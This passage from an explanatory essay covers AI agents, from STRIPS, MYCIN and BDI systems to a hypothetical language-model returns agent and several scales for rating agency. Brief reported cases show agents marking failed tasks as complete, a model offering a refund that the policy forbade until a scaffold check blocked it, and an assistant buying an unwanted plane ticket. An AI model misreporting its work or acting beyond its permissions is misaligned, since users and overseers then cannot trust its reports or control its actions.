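In larger problems, many operators can look relevant, and some choices do not lead to the goal. STRIPS then has to search a tree of possible states and return to earlier branches when one fails.

### Finding the door closed

The plan assumes that the door is open. If somebody has closed it since the robot last looked, the plan is wrong, although the reasoning behind it was sound. A second program, PLANEX1, handled such problems for Shakey by carrying out only the part of a plan that was still necessary and repeating parts if required (Fikes, 1971, *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*).

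To do this, the program needs a record of what each step is for. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson store a plan in a "triangle table", which records what each step makes true and which later steps depend on it. The program can use the table to work out what must be true at any given step for the rest of the plan to succeed. It looks for the latest step from which the plan would still work and continues from there.

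In the example, step 2 requires the robot to be next to the box, both to be in room A, and the door to be open. Starting from step 1 requires the same things, except that the robot need not be next to the box yet. The monitor can therefore respond to surprises in different ways:

- If somebody has already carried the box into room B, the goal is true and the robot can stop.
- If the robot's wheels slip and it stops short of the box, it cannot push yet, but everything that step 1 needs is still true. The robot repeats step 1 without making a new plan.
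- If the robot reaches the box and its camera shows that the door is closed, the plan will not work from either step, because neither of them opens doors. The monitor returns the problem to STRIPS.

STRIPS now searches again from the corrected state, in which the robot is next to the box and the door is closed. Pushing requires an open door, and opening the door requires the robot to be next to it. But the delete list for "go to door" removes "robot is next to box", so the robot will have to come back. The new plan has four steps:

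1. Go to the door.
2. Open the door.
3. Go to the box.
4. Push the box through the door.

Without delete lists, the program would leave out step 3, and the robot would try to push a box that was on the other side of the room. If the robot had no arm but the model included a route through a third room, the same search could find it instead.

A programmer could also write a rule for the closed door, but that rule would have to include the return to the box. Another rule would have to cover a closed door with a second box in front of it. With a planner, the programmer describes each action once and the program finds the combinations. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, by Fikes and colleagues, extended this by replacing the particular boxes and doors in a finished plan with variables, so that STRIPS could reuse the whole plan as a single action in later problems. A researcher's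 blog post of the same title reports that a planning system presented at AAAI 2026 used two of the paper's ideas to beat the state of the art.

This kind of repair depends on accurate descriptions of the actions, because STRIPS revises its plan in response to events but does not revise those descriptions. If the door is locked and the description of "open door" leaves out locks, the robot will try the handle, observe that the door is still closed, and have no basis in its model for trying anything else.

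### Why MYCIN's search is not a plan

A system can use rules and have a goal at the same time. MYCIN consisted almost entirely of rules, yet it began each consultation with a goal, divided it into subgoals, and asked only questions that served them. Having a goal therefore doesn't separate agents from rule-based systems. This overlap also matters for regulation, since the EU's AI Act excludes some software that runs on rules written by people.

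The order of MYCIN's questions varied with the patient for the physician's convenience. *Major Lessons from This Work* describes the program as searching a fixed list of 120 organisms, and notes that it could have tested each one in turn. That would have made the consultation tedious, but the diagnoses would have been the same. Asking where a sample came from does not change the patient, so one question cannot undo the conditions needed for another.

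Shakey's actions change the world, and a plan fails if its steps are in the wrong order. The robot cannot push the box before it has opened the door, and it cannot open the door without leaving the box. STRIPS has to work out an order for each case, and the results of one action can lead it to change the remaining steps. MYCIN revised its conclusions as answers came in, and its rules estimated how likely a drug was to work, but it stopped after printing a recommendation. If the patient got worse, the physician had to notice and could then start a new consultation and enter the drugs already given.

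A version of MYCIN that handled the cracked kettle would be a more capable form of the rule-based program. It could ask the customer when the kettle arrived and whether only the lid was damaged, skip irrelevant questions, and recommend a refund with a certainty of 0.8. A version of STRIPS could find the order, issue the refund, book a courier, and look for another courier if the booking failed.

The STRIPS version would need much more help than a language model does. STRIPS could choose its own steps, but it needed a completely stated goal. Fikes and Nilsson define success as a formula that the program can prove true in the final state, so the shop could ask for "the customer has a full refund and the courier has collected the kettle". It could not ask the planner to "sort this out", because no formula in the model corresponds to those words. Somebody would first have to decide what counts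 as sorted out, whereas a language model does part of that work itself. Foster's definition requires an agent to generate its own policy without a formal model of the task, so it would exclude the STRIPS version, although Russell and Norvig would call it a goal-based agent.

### Plans with gaps in them

STRIPS completed its plan before the robot moved. That works best if little changes between planning and acting. *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) acknowledged that research had concentrated on single robots with single goals in "static environments". People rarely plan this way. Someone who decides in March to visit a friend in June doesn't yet choose a train, a seat or what to pack.

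The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of intention on this observation in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). In his account, plans are typically partial. People settle on an end and fill in the means later, when they know more. They also cannot reconsider every option at every moment, because their reasoning powers are limited, and a plan saves them from having to.

A partial plan can guide someone's thinking before it is complete. Once the traveller has decided to visit in June, they have to work out how to get there. The decision also rules out options that conflict with it, such as a work trip on the same weekend. Intentions differ from desires in this respect, since someone can want to spend the same weekend in two cities but cannot sensibly intend to. The decision also has some stability, because the traveller would gain little from making it if they reconsidered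 it every morning.

The drawback of stable plans is that people will sometimes keep to one when reconsidering would have led them to choose something else. Bratman argues that a habit of reconsidering only in certain circumstances can be reasonable overall, even if it sometimes gives a worse result than constant reconsideration would.

Researchers turned this account into software known as belief-desire-intention, or BDI, systems. An early example was the Procedural Reasoning System, which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky developed at SRI in the 1980s. In these systems, beliefs are stored information about the world, desires are goals that the system could pursue, and intentions are the goals and plans to which it has committed itself. A typical program repeats a cycle:

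1. It updates its beliefs from new observations.
2. It identifies goals and plans that those beliefs make possible.
3. It selects some of them, taking account of its existing intentions.
4. It carries out the next step of an intention, then returns to the start.

Most BDI systems choose from a library of recipes written by programmers, whereas STRIPS builds plans from individual actions. Each recipe has a goal and conditions under which it is suitable. A step in a recipe can itself be a goal, and the system chooses a recipe for that goal only when it reaches the step. In the returns example, a recipe for complaints might consist of "find out what the customer wants", "provide the remedy" and "confirm". The system would choose between its refund and replacement recipes only after the customer had answered.

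This puts BDI systems somewhere between MYCIN and STRIPS. People wrote the recipes in advance, as they wrote MYCIN's rules, but the system combines them during the task and can switch to another recipe if one fails. A definition that only requires a system to "plan" leaves it unclear whether choosing recipes from a library counts as planning.

### How often to reconsider

Bratman's theory does not specify how stubborn an agent should be. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presents a simulated grid for studying this by experiment. Conditions in Tileworld change unpredictably while a simulated robot works, and researchers can adjust both the robot and the world. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the best reasoning strategy would depend largely on the environment.

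In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to test how strongly an agent should commit to a plan. Holes, each worth a certain number of points, appeared at random on the grid and disappeared after a while. The agent chose a hole, planned a path to it and scored if it arrived in time. Kinny and Georgeff measured the agent's effectiveness as the share of the available points it collected.

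They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, how much time the agent spent planning, and how committed it was to its plans. A "bold" agent completed its current plan before considering another, while a "cautious" agent reconsidered after every step.

Suppose a hole is ten steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and making a plan takes two. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 12 units. The cautious agent plans before each step and needs 10 × 3 = 30 units. If the hole lasts for 20 units, only the bold agent scores. But if the hole disappears after the bold agent has taken three steps, it still walks the other seven, while a cautious agent would soon have turned towards another hole.

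The experiments also showed that bold agents did better in slowly changing worlds, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents could do better if planning was quick enough. Caution was no disadvantage when planning took no time.

Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that reconsidered their plans in response to particular events. A bold agent that stopped when its target disappeared did better than one that carried on, and responding when a closer hole appeared could improve it further. These agents avoided most of the work of constant planning because they reconsidered only when something relevant to the plan had changed.

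Tileworld is much simpler than a laboratory or a shop. The agent could see the whole grid and always knew which events mattered, since a hole either existed or did not. A returns system that followed the event-based strategy would reconsider its plan when a courier rejected a booking or the customer wrote again, but someone would have to decide which of the customer's messages called for a new plan. A reply such as "Thanks, got it" probably wouldn't, but "Actually, I've glued the lid" might, especially if the courier was already on the way.

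## A language model that handles a product return: planning from a vague request

The fifth returns system consists of a language model, a set of tools, and a program, which developers call a scaffold, that keeps calling the model until the model's output contains no more tool requests. The system has no library of recipes and no formal description of what a refund does. Its cycle is much like that of a BDI system, except that the model generates the steps as it goes.

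### The loop

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of its 2026 documentation for developers, describes the cycle behind its coding tool, Claude Code:

1. The scaffold sends the model a request, along with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), descriptions of the tools, and the conversation so far.
2. The model replies with text, requests to use tools, or both.
3. The scaffold runs the requested tools and adds the results to the conversation.
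4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model replies without requesting a tool.
5. The scaffold returns that last reply, with a record of what the run cost.

The model keeps nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to resend the conversation each time, including earlier tool results. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents a similar coding tool, describes its scaffold as "purely mechanical", with the model deciding when to stop and no hidden calls for planning. Shakey's plan was a table that a second program could inspect, whereas the only readable plan here is the text the model writes, which the scaffold does not use.

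### One run, step by step

The run below is hypothetical, but its rules come from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test in which a model serves simulated customers in a simulated shop. The shop's policy requires the model to get an explicit yes from the customer before changing an order, and it allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The model should transfer customers to a person only if it cannot handle the request itself. In the test's successor, the policy has 1,158 words and the model has 15 tools, according to *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026).

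Suppose the kettle shop adopts these rules, adds a tool for sending replacements, and ends the system prompt with "sort this out for the customer".

1. A customer who has logged in writes that the kettle she ordered arrived with a cracked lid. The scaffold places her message after the system prompt and the tool descriptions, then calls the model. The developer wrote the prompt and chose the tools long before.
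2. The model writes a first plan: find the order, check that it is recent enough, offer a refund to her card, and book a courier. Neither the developer nor the scaffold specified these steps. In the same reply, the model requests the order lookup.
3. The scaffold runs the lookup without asking anyone, because the developer approved this tool in advance. It only reads records.
4. The result is unexpected. The kettle was a gift, and the shop delivered it to the customer's brother. The card that paid for it has since expired, and her account has no gift card. The scaffold adds the record to the conversation, but the model has to recognise that these details matter.
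5. The model revises its plan. The shop cannot refund the card, and a courier who went to the customer's home would find no kettle. The model could send a replacement to the brother and have the courier collect the cracked kettle there, or pass the case to a member of staff who can arrange a refund. It doesn't know which she would prefer, so it asks. This reply contains no tool request, so the loop pauses until she answers.
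6. She says yes to a new kettle. The model requests the replacement and then the courier. The developer has set a limit of $50 for replacements without staff approval, and the scaffold enforces it. If the kettle had cost more and staff had refused, the model would have received the refusal as a tool result and could have tried something else.
7. The model looks up the order again to check that the replacement and the courier booking exist. The developer could have required this check, but in this run the model chose to make it.
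8. The model tells the customer what will happen and requests no more tools, so the scaffold ends the run. If the model had kept repeating itself, the developer's cap of 20 turns would have stopped it.

A loop can end without the task being done. GitHub's tool sends one signal whenever the loop ends and another only if the model marks the task complete. The model can also mark a task complete when it isn't. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen systems on simulated business tasks and found 650 runs in which the reply was acceptable but the work failed other checks. In one, a duplicated checkout gave a customer 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

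The scaffold can also contribute to replanning. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) traces an actual model run in which a simulated customer returned a $989.70 tablet he had bought with a gift card and asked for the refund on his Mastercard. The model had read the order and had the policy in its prompt, yet it offered the Mastercard refund, and he agreed. The scaffold, which checks each proposed change against rules written in code, blocked the refund and gave the model the reason. The model explained the problem, the customer grudgingly accepted a refund to the gift card, and the second attempt went through. Without the check, the model might never have revised its plan.

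### The same case in a fixed workflow

The fourth system runs the same steps for every message. The customer didn't give an order number, so suppose the shop's web form adds it. The model extracts the complaint, and the code confirms that the kettle is returnable and was bought recently enough. The model drafts a polite reply promising a refund to the original card, and the code sends it with a return label.

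Each step works as designed, but the customer now has a return label for a kettle that is in her brother's kitchen, and the refund will fail when the parcel reaches the warehouse. The model might have spotted both problems, but no step gave it the delivery address or the card's expiry date, and it had no way to request them.

A developer who had thought of expired cards could have added a check that sends those orders to an employee. This would probably serve the customer well, but the employee would then do the planning. Gifts would need another check, and so would gifts bought with expired cards if the shop wanted to handle them automatically. The workflow would still fail on any case that nobody had foreseen.

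In exchange, the shop knows what the workflow can do. The workflow has no step for sending a replacement kettle, so it cannot send two by mistake. Anthropic's 2024 guide recommends the simplest design that works, because agents cost more and their errors can compound.

Some designs combine the two. The reference system that Banerjee and colleagues built divides the work into nodes. The developer gives each node its own instructions and tools and limits what can happen there, while the model chooses which node to use. In one recorded run, it turned down an invalid transfer, then selected the transfer node again after the user corrected the request.

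### Degrees of control

Anthropic distinguishes workflows from agents by whether code written in advance or the model itself determines the path. One of the five workflow patterns in its guide, "orchestrator-workers", hardly fits this definition of a workflow because the model directs much of the process. A central model breaks a task into subtasks that nobody defined beforehand, then hands them to other model calls. A later guide, *Building Effective AI Agents*, adds that agents can recover from errors and persist towards a goal.

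*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single dividing line with five levels, ranked by how much of the program's flow the model controls.

| Level | What the model controls | Example from the returns desk |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the program's flow | The chatbot |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | A classifier whose label triggers either the refund process or the repair process |
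| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs | A model that chooses once between the refund and replacement tools |
| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue, and what to do next | The model with tools |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | A model that writes its own refund program |

The rule-based program has no learned model, so it isn't on the scale. The fixed workflow is a simple processor if the model only drafts text. If the policy check depends on the complaint the model extracted, the model's output affects which branch the code takes, and the workflow is a router.

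The scale is more informative than a yes-or-no test, but it doesn't measure what a system can affect. A coding assistant that writes and runs a short script in a sealed test folder seems to reach the top level, while a returns agent with unlimited refunds stays one level below. Elsewhere, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude the assistant in its sealed folder. The definition matters because they argue that risks to people increase as users give up control, and that nobody should therefore develop fully autonomous agents. Claude Code can already write and run code, within permissions its users set.

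Their definition of an AI agent also fits the scale poorly. It requires a system to create "context-specific plans", which simple processors and routers don't do, yet the scale includes both among its five levels of AI agent.

### From ReAct to current systems

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) popularized the loop. Researchers had mostly studied reasoning and acting in language models separately, and ReAct alternated them. To answer a factual question, a model would write a thought about what it needed to know, search Wikipedia, read the result, and write another thought. The thoughts were meant to help it "induce, track, and update action plans", while the search results corrected errors that would otherwise carry over into later thoughts.

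It was less clear that the written thoughts caused the success. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varied the reasoning in the examples that models received before attempting simulated household tasks. The models did as well or better when the reasoning gave weaker or irrelevant guidance. At least for models of that generation, a sensible written plan was poor evidence that the plan had guided the model's actions.

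Current systems still use the loop, but developers now train models to request tools in a set format. They also use reinforcement learning to improve the models' reasoning, rewarding attempts that end in a correct answer or a completed task. As a result, the models no longer need worked examples of how to think. In Anthropic's software, developers can also choose how much reasoning the model does, from "low" effort for listing files to "max" for problems that need deep analysis.

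Runs have become longer too. A complex coding request can involve dozens of tool calls, and when the conversation gets too long, the scaffold summarises the older parts. Anthropic's software sets no limit on turns or spending by default, though its documentation recommends a budget. A model can also start subagents, which are separate model runs with their own tasks. In the kettle case, the main model could have a subagent compare couriers and report only the best slot, and the cost would count towards the main run's budget.

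Some of a system's persistence comes from the scaffold. When GitHub's tool works without supervision and the model stops before declaring the task complete, the scaffold inserts a message that the model receives as if a user had written it. The message includes the line "If you were planning, stop planning and start implementing." Someone who saw only the finished work might attribute all of the persistence to the model.

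### How the gaps in the goal get filled

The request "Sort this out for the customer" didn't specify whether to send a refund or a replacement kettle, where to send the courier, or whether to tell the brother. The model filled these gaps in four ways.

The developer's instructions settled some of the questions the request left open. The policy did not allow a refund to a different card, so a replacement was the only remedy the model could provide by itself.

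The environment supplied other details, such as the brother's address, but the order record also made the goal less clear. Before the lookup, "the customer" could only mean the buyer. The record showed that someone else had the broken kettle, so "the customer" could now mean either person. The unsolved questions Foster lists include whether an observation may change an agent's goal or only its beliefs about how to reach it.

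The model relied on defaults from its training when the prompt had no instructions, such as on whether to email the brother or mention the price to him. A model trained on human writing and on people's ratings of its answers would probably do neither. These defaults are the hardest to check, because nobody wrote them down for this shop and the developer may discover one only when it turns out to be wrong.

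The model filled the last gap by asking the customer. Whether a system asks or guesses depends partly on its developer, so the same model could ask the customer in one product and choose for her in another. Anthropic's software includes a tool for asking the user questions, while in its unsupervised mode, GitHub instructs a model with open questions to "make decisions and keep working".

In *τ-bench*, the model often has to ask the simulated customers what they want because it cannot see their preferences. One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but if she can only do one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money. Yao, Shinn and their colleagues wrote the customers' hidden instructions so that only one final state of the database is correct. This makes the result easy to score, even though the model starts without knowing the full goal.

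### Planning or imitating plans

Language models learn from text that contains many plans, including customer-service scripts, so a model that produces "find the order, offer a refund, book a courier" could be repeating a familiar script rather than planning. For several years the evidence favoured this view, because models failed simple planning problems and some solved none when researchers replaced meaningful names with random strings.

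In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) repeated this kind of test with newer models. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, such as stacking blocks and transporting goods. For each task, the models received a formal description like those classical planners use and had to write a complete plan without tools. A separate program then checked every step. The table shows how many tasks some of the systems solved.

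| System | Meaningful names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a prizewinning classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Memory may have helped with some of these. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains despite the random names, for example by identifying a grid with pushable boxes as the puzzle game Sokoban. But it never recognised the other four, and its total on those fell by only seven tasks. Some of the models' valid plans also had more than 200 steps, and it is hard to see how a model could produce these by copying the general look of a plan.

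Unlike classical planners, the models can still produce invalid plans and may miss a plan that exists. They also use orders of magnitude more energy. GPT-5's drop from 205 to 152 also shows that it relied on the meaning of the names. This dependence would matter less in a real shop, where the names do have meanings.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the sceptics better support. The researchers tested smaller models, with up to 27 billion parameters, on 1,040 questions about parts of planning. A statistical analysis of the answers suggested two separate abilities. The first is judging whether an action is possible now and what it would change. The second is reasoning about the whole problem, such as whether any sequence of actions could reach a goal, or which facts every successful plan must make true at some point. Larger models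 and longer reasoning improved the first ability but barely affected the second, and strength in one did not make up for weakness in the other.

In the kettle case, the model needs only the first ability to see that the refund tool will reject an expired card. It needs the second to see that no combination of the available tools can refund this customer, so it should stop trying and involve a person. A system that was good only at the first might try one payment method after another. The results of Huang and colleagues are relevant to a shop that runs a small model to save money. They don't contradict the results of Corrêa and colleagues, whose best models were far more capable.

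Other researchers look for planning inside the model, even when it hasn't written out a plan. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave models unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an accountant", a model has to take the noun into account before it writes "an". In a 14-billion-parameter model, they found internal features that represented "accountant". Switching off such features made "an" less likely, and amplifying them in cases that models had got wrong made it more likely.

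They require this kind of intervention because being able to predict a model's outputs from its internal state is weak evidence that the model is planning. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, an observer can predict its next outputs even though the model isn't planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) draws the same distinction between information researchers can detect in a model and information the model uses.

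The planning they found was limited. When completing rhyming couplets, even the larger models seldom shaped a line in advance to suit its rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026), by contrast, reports implicit planning in 23 models, in both rhymes and question answering. These studies examined planning over a few words in fairly small models, so they provide little evidence about a returns agent that writes out its steps and sees the result of each one.

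The best language models now do more than imitate plans, but it is still uncertain whether a particular written plan guides what the model does next. A tester can avoid that uncertainty by changing the environment, such as the order record, and checking what the model does. If the record shows a valid card and the customer's own address, the model should offer a refund and send the courier to her, whatever its written reasoning looks like.

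### What separates these systems from earlier agents

The Remote Agent, a program that Foster cites, planned a spacecraft's actions about 25 years ago, but it searched within a model that engineers had supplied. The returns agent had to work out during the run which facts mattered. For example, nobody had told it that a gift might be at a different address from the buyer.

Corrêa and colleagues gave the models complete descriptions of every action, so their test measures the search that classical planners could already do rather than the ability Foster considers new. A model could score well on it and still fail to identify a birthday message as relevant to a courier booking.

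Foster's definition requires an interface to the environment and memory that persists across interactions and influences later behaviour, as well as a goal and the ability to generate a policy. The memory requirement excludes a language model on its own and may also exclude the returns agent. The conversation serves as memory during a run, but if the scaffold deletes it afterwards, nothing from the kettle case can affect the next one. Foster also expects agents to decide when to act, whereas the returns agent waits for a customer to write. The shop could change both without altering the model, by letting the agent keep notes between cases and check for failed deliveries overnight.

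Foster treats authority as a relationship between an agent and whoever it acts for, so it is not part of the definition of an agent. A refund tool makes the model able to send money, but doesn't determine which purposes justify doing so. In the kettle run, the scaffold enforces the $50 limit in code. The rule that the customer must first say yes appears only in the system prompt, so it depends on the model following it.

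## The 2023 proposal to treat agency as a matter of degree

Foster describes a continuum of systems but reserves the word "agent" for those at one end of it. In 2023, Chan and colleagues instead treated agency as a matter of degree, with no cutoff for what counts as an agent. They listed four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, particularly in combination. Other researchers have proposed similar rating scales, and a public catalogue of AI agents used the four characteristics to decide which products to include.

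### Reasons for avoiding a yes-or-no definition

Chan and colleagues wanted researchers to anticipate the harms that could arise as companies released systems with more agency. For that, they only needed to say that one system has more agency than another. A definition would also have committed them to one side of an old dispute, since philosophers, psychologists, sociologists and computer scientists mean different things by "agency".

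They kept the word because they disagreed with the view that developers fully control what their software does. That view suits programs that follow explicit instructions. But a machine-learning system can work correctly and still reach its goal in a way nobody foresaw. One of their examples is AlphaGo's apparently confusing move 37 in the match it won against the Go champion Lee Sedol.

### The four characteristics

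Each characteristic is a matter of degree:

- Underspecification is how far a system can accomplish a goal that its operators or designers give it without their specifying how.
- Directness of impact is how far its actions affect the world without a person mediating or intervening.
- Goal-directedness is how far it acts as if its developers had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
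- Long-term planning is how far its developers designed or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, to predict things over a long time horizon, or both.

The last of these is broader than its name suggests because it includes prediction. A climate model that forecasts temperatures for 2100 would score well on that part, although it doesn't decide anything.

Chan and colleagues illustrate an increase in agency by comparing two ways of compiling a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, opens the results, reads the papers, follows up their bibliographies and writes the text. A more agentic system would need only the topic. It would look through the related work by itself, even if the user could not say which papers were relevant. WebGPT, a research system that OpenAI introduced in 2021, could do some of this. The comparison is convincing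 because the task stays the same while the system takes over the person's steps.

Long-term planning is on the list partly because of recommendation systems. Some companies train these systems to increase users' engagement over months, which rewards them for changing what people like if that raises engagement later. The damage could be hard to notice because each recommendation may look harmless on its own.

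### Delegation, and a robot that has none

Chan and colleagues took some of their intuition from principal-agent theory, which economists use to study delegation. A principal, such as a shop owner, gives a task to an agent, such as a manager. The manager acts on the owner's behalf, perhaps for years, and the owner doesn't explain how to do each part of the job. These features correspond to directness of impact, long-term planning and underspecification. The theory also assumes that the principal and agent have different information and incentives, which is why delegation can go wrong. Chan and colleagues treat people as principals and algorithmic systems as agents.

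Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy, which they define, following an earlier author, as the ability to operate for a long time without a human operator. They say that many factory robots "are autonomous but do not have agency", because the robots stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making.

This example fits the proposal badly, because "do not have agency" is a yes-or-no verdict and confinement to a factory is not one of the four characteristics. A welding robot would even rate highly on directness of impact, since it works on the car door without a human intermediary. It has little agency mainly because engineers specified its movements in advance, leaving it nothing to work out.

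The proposal also overlaps with research on automated decision-making, in which an algorithm makes a decision or applies a policy without human intervention, such as refusing a claim for benefits. Chan and colleagues expect many of the same harms but see two differences. They emphasise the lack of low-level instructions, while software that decides benefits claims may follow an explicit formula. They were also concerned with systems that make decisions over long periods in open-ended environments, which few organisations had released to the public by 2023.

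### Whether the word hides the people responsible

Some critics object that calling software an agent distracts from the people behind it. If a shop announces that its agent refused a refund, it may sound as if nobody at the shop was responsible. Some writers go further and call AI agency a myth that hides developers' decisions and the often exploitative human labour these systems depend on.

Chan and colleagues share the concern but keep the term. They separate agency from moral responsibility and point out that the law already does something similar when it holds an employer liable for negligent hiring, even though the employee who caused the harm chose what to do. They also want people to look beyond individual developers to the economic incentives and company cultures that influence them. They think that denying the agency of software is risky too, because people who consider it impossible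 will not notice when they are handing over decisions.

Comparing an AI agent to an employee is less helpful when it is unclear who the employer is. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the hypothetical example of a user outside Japan who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Four parties could have helped prevent this, and each can blame the others. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the company that built the assistant could have required approval for purchases, the user could have refused to let it spend money, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent.

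Shavit and colleagues propose that at least one person, company or other legal entity be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agentic system causes. They also want the parties to agree on basic good practice, so that it is possible to identify who departed from it.

Staufer and colleagues found the same difficulty in products already on sale. Businesses use HubSpot's Breeze platform to set up agents that run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and the businesses cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. It can therefore be unclear who is responsible, even when no one blames the software.

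### Two other graded accounts

Shavit and colleagues also reject a clear line between agents and other AI systems. They use "agenticness" to mean how well a system can adapt to circumstances and reach complex goals in complex environments with little direct supervision, and they divide it into four components.

| Component | What it measures | Their example of a higher and a lower score |
|---|---|---|
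| Goal complexity | How hard the goals would be for a person, and how wide a range the system can achieve | A system that answers questions about law and programming; a classifier that only labels texts as one or the other |
| Environmental complexity | How many domains, parties and tools are involved, and for how long | An expert at any board game; an expert at chess alone |
| Adaptability | How well it handles unexpected circumstances | A human customer-service worker; a rule-based customer-service system |
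| Independent execution | How reliably it reaches its goals with little supervision | A car that can drive itself in some conditions; an ordinary car |

The proposal places classifiers and rule-based systems low on the same scale as agents. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* follows this approach and sketches ChatGPT and an image segmentation program on one chart with four axes. But it also says that ChatGPT alone would not count as agentic, which reintroduces a dividing line between agentic and non-agentic systems.

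Shavit and colleagues give more weight to competence than Chan and colleagues do. Suppose a returns system works unsupervised for a month and books the wrong courier every day. It has a lot of agency by Chan and colleagues' criteria, because nobody tells it how to work or checks what it does. It would score worse on Shavit and colleagues' criterion of independent execution, which requires a system to reach its goals reliably. Shavit and colleagues say that agenticness differs from performance, but their definitions don't fully separate the two. A measure that gives an unreliable system a lower score could be misleading when used to anticipate harm.

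In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel (2025) compare seven definitions from computer science and draw four properties from them, each with levels from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the ability to act without external direction, efficacy is the ability to affect an environment, and generality is the range of tasks a system can handle. The fourth property, goal complexity, has the following levels.

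| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| GC.0 | It pursues no goal |
| GC.1 | It pursues a single goal fairly directly |
| GC.2 | It pursues a single goal through a more complex sequence of actions |
| GC.3 | It breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly |
| GC.4 | It balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them difficult in themselves |
| GC.5 | It does all of this, generates its own goals without limit and interprets underspecified objectives |

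Unlike Chan and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that something is not an agent if it pursues no goal or cannot influence its environment. Their top level combines interpreting vague objectives with inventing goals, though a system can do either without the other. The model told to "sort this out for the customer" had to interpret a vague objective but did not invent its own goals, so it would probably belong at GC.4, with one ability from the level above.

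Efficacy is itself a combination of two ratings. Let $i$ be 1, 2 or 3 for a system with constrained, intermediate or comprehensive influence on its environment. Let $j$ be 1 for a simulated environment, 2 for one that the system affects only through people, and 3 for the physical world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the results as a grid, and its values fit the formula

$$E = i + j - 1.$$

A system with complete control of a simulated world scores 3 (3 + 1 − 1), as does a robot with constrained influence on the physical world (1 + 3 − 1). The proposal presents the grid as a starting point whose weights may need to change. The grid also has no obvious place for a refund, which reaches the customer's account without a human intermediary but moves no physical object.

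### Adding the dimensions together

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply their levels to four systems. Two are language models from 2022 and 2024. Current models are far more capable, but the profiles still illustrate the method.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
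| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The car scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy, because it drives on real roads without a human at the controls. Claude scores higher on generality, because the car can only drive. The simplest way to rank them is to add up the levels, which gives the car 14 and Claude 13.

That result assumes that every dimension matters equally. If autonomy, efficacy and generality have weights $w_A$, $w_E$ and $w_G$, the car's lead is

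$$w_A + w_E - w_G,$$

since the two are level on goal complexity. The systems tie if generality counts double, at 16 each, and Claude leads by 19 to 18 if it counts triple. Nothing in the framework determines the weights.

The numbers also show the order of the levels but not the distance between them. Moving from one domain of tasks to several might be a much larger step than moving from intermediate to high autonomy. If the third level of generality were worth five points instead of three, Claude would lead by 15 to 14 with equal weights.

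Some comparisons don't depend on how the dimensions are weighted. Claude is at least as high as ChatGPT-3.5 on all four dimensions and higher on three, so it is more agentic on any reasonable weighting. Claude and the car also both rank above AlphaGo. The order of the other three of the six possible pairs depends on the weights, so "more agentic than" is meaningful for only some pairs of systems. The literature review is an easy case, because the system that compiles the review takes over steps that the search engine left to a person.

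Kasirzadeh and Gabriel link each dimension to a different kind of oversight, so they don't need a single ranking. High autonomy calls for continuous monitoring and a way to override the system, while high efficacy calls for safety measures that match the damage the system could do. Complex goals make it harder to check whether the system is pursuing the right ones. Generality affects whether rules for one industry are enough. A regulator could use the profiles of the car and Claude without deciding which is more of an agent, but legislators writing a law for every system above a certain level of agency would have to decide how much weight to give each dimension.

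### Using degrees to choose a sample

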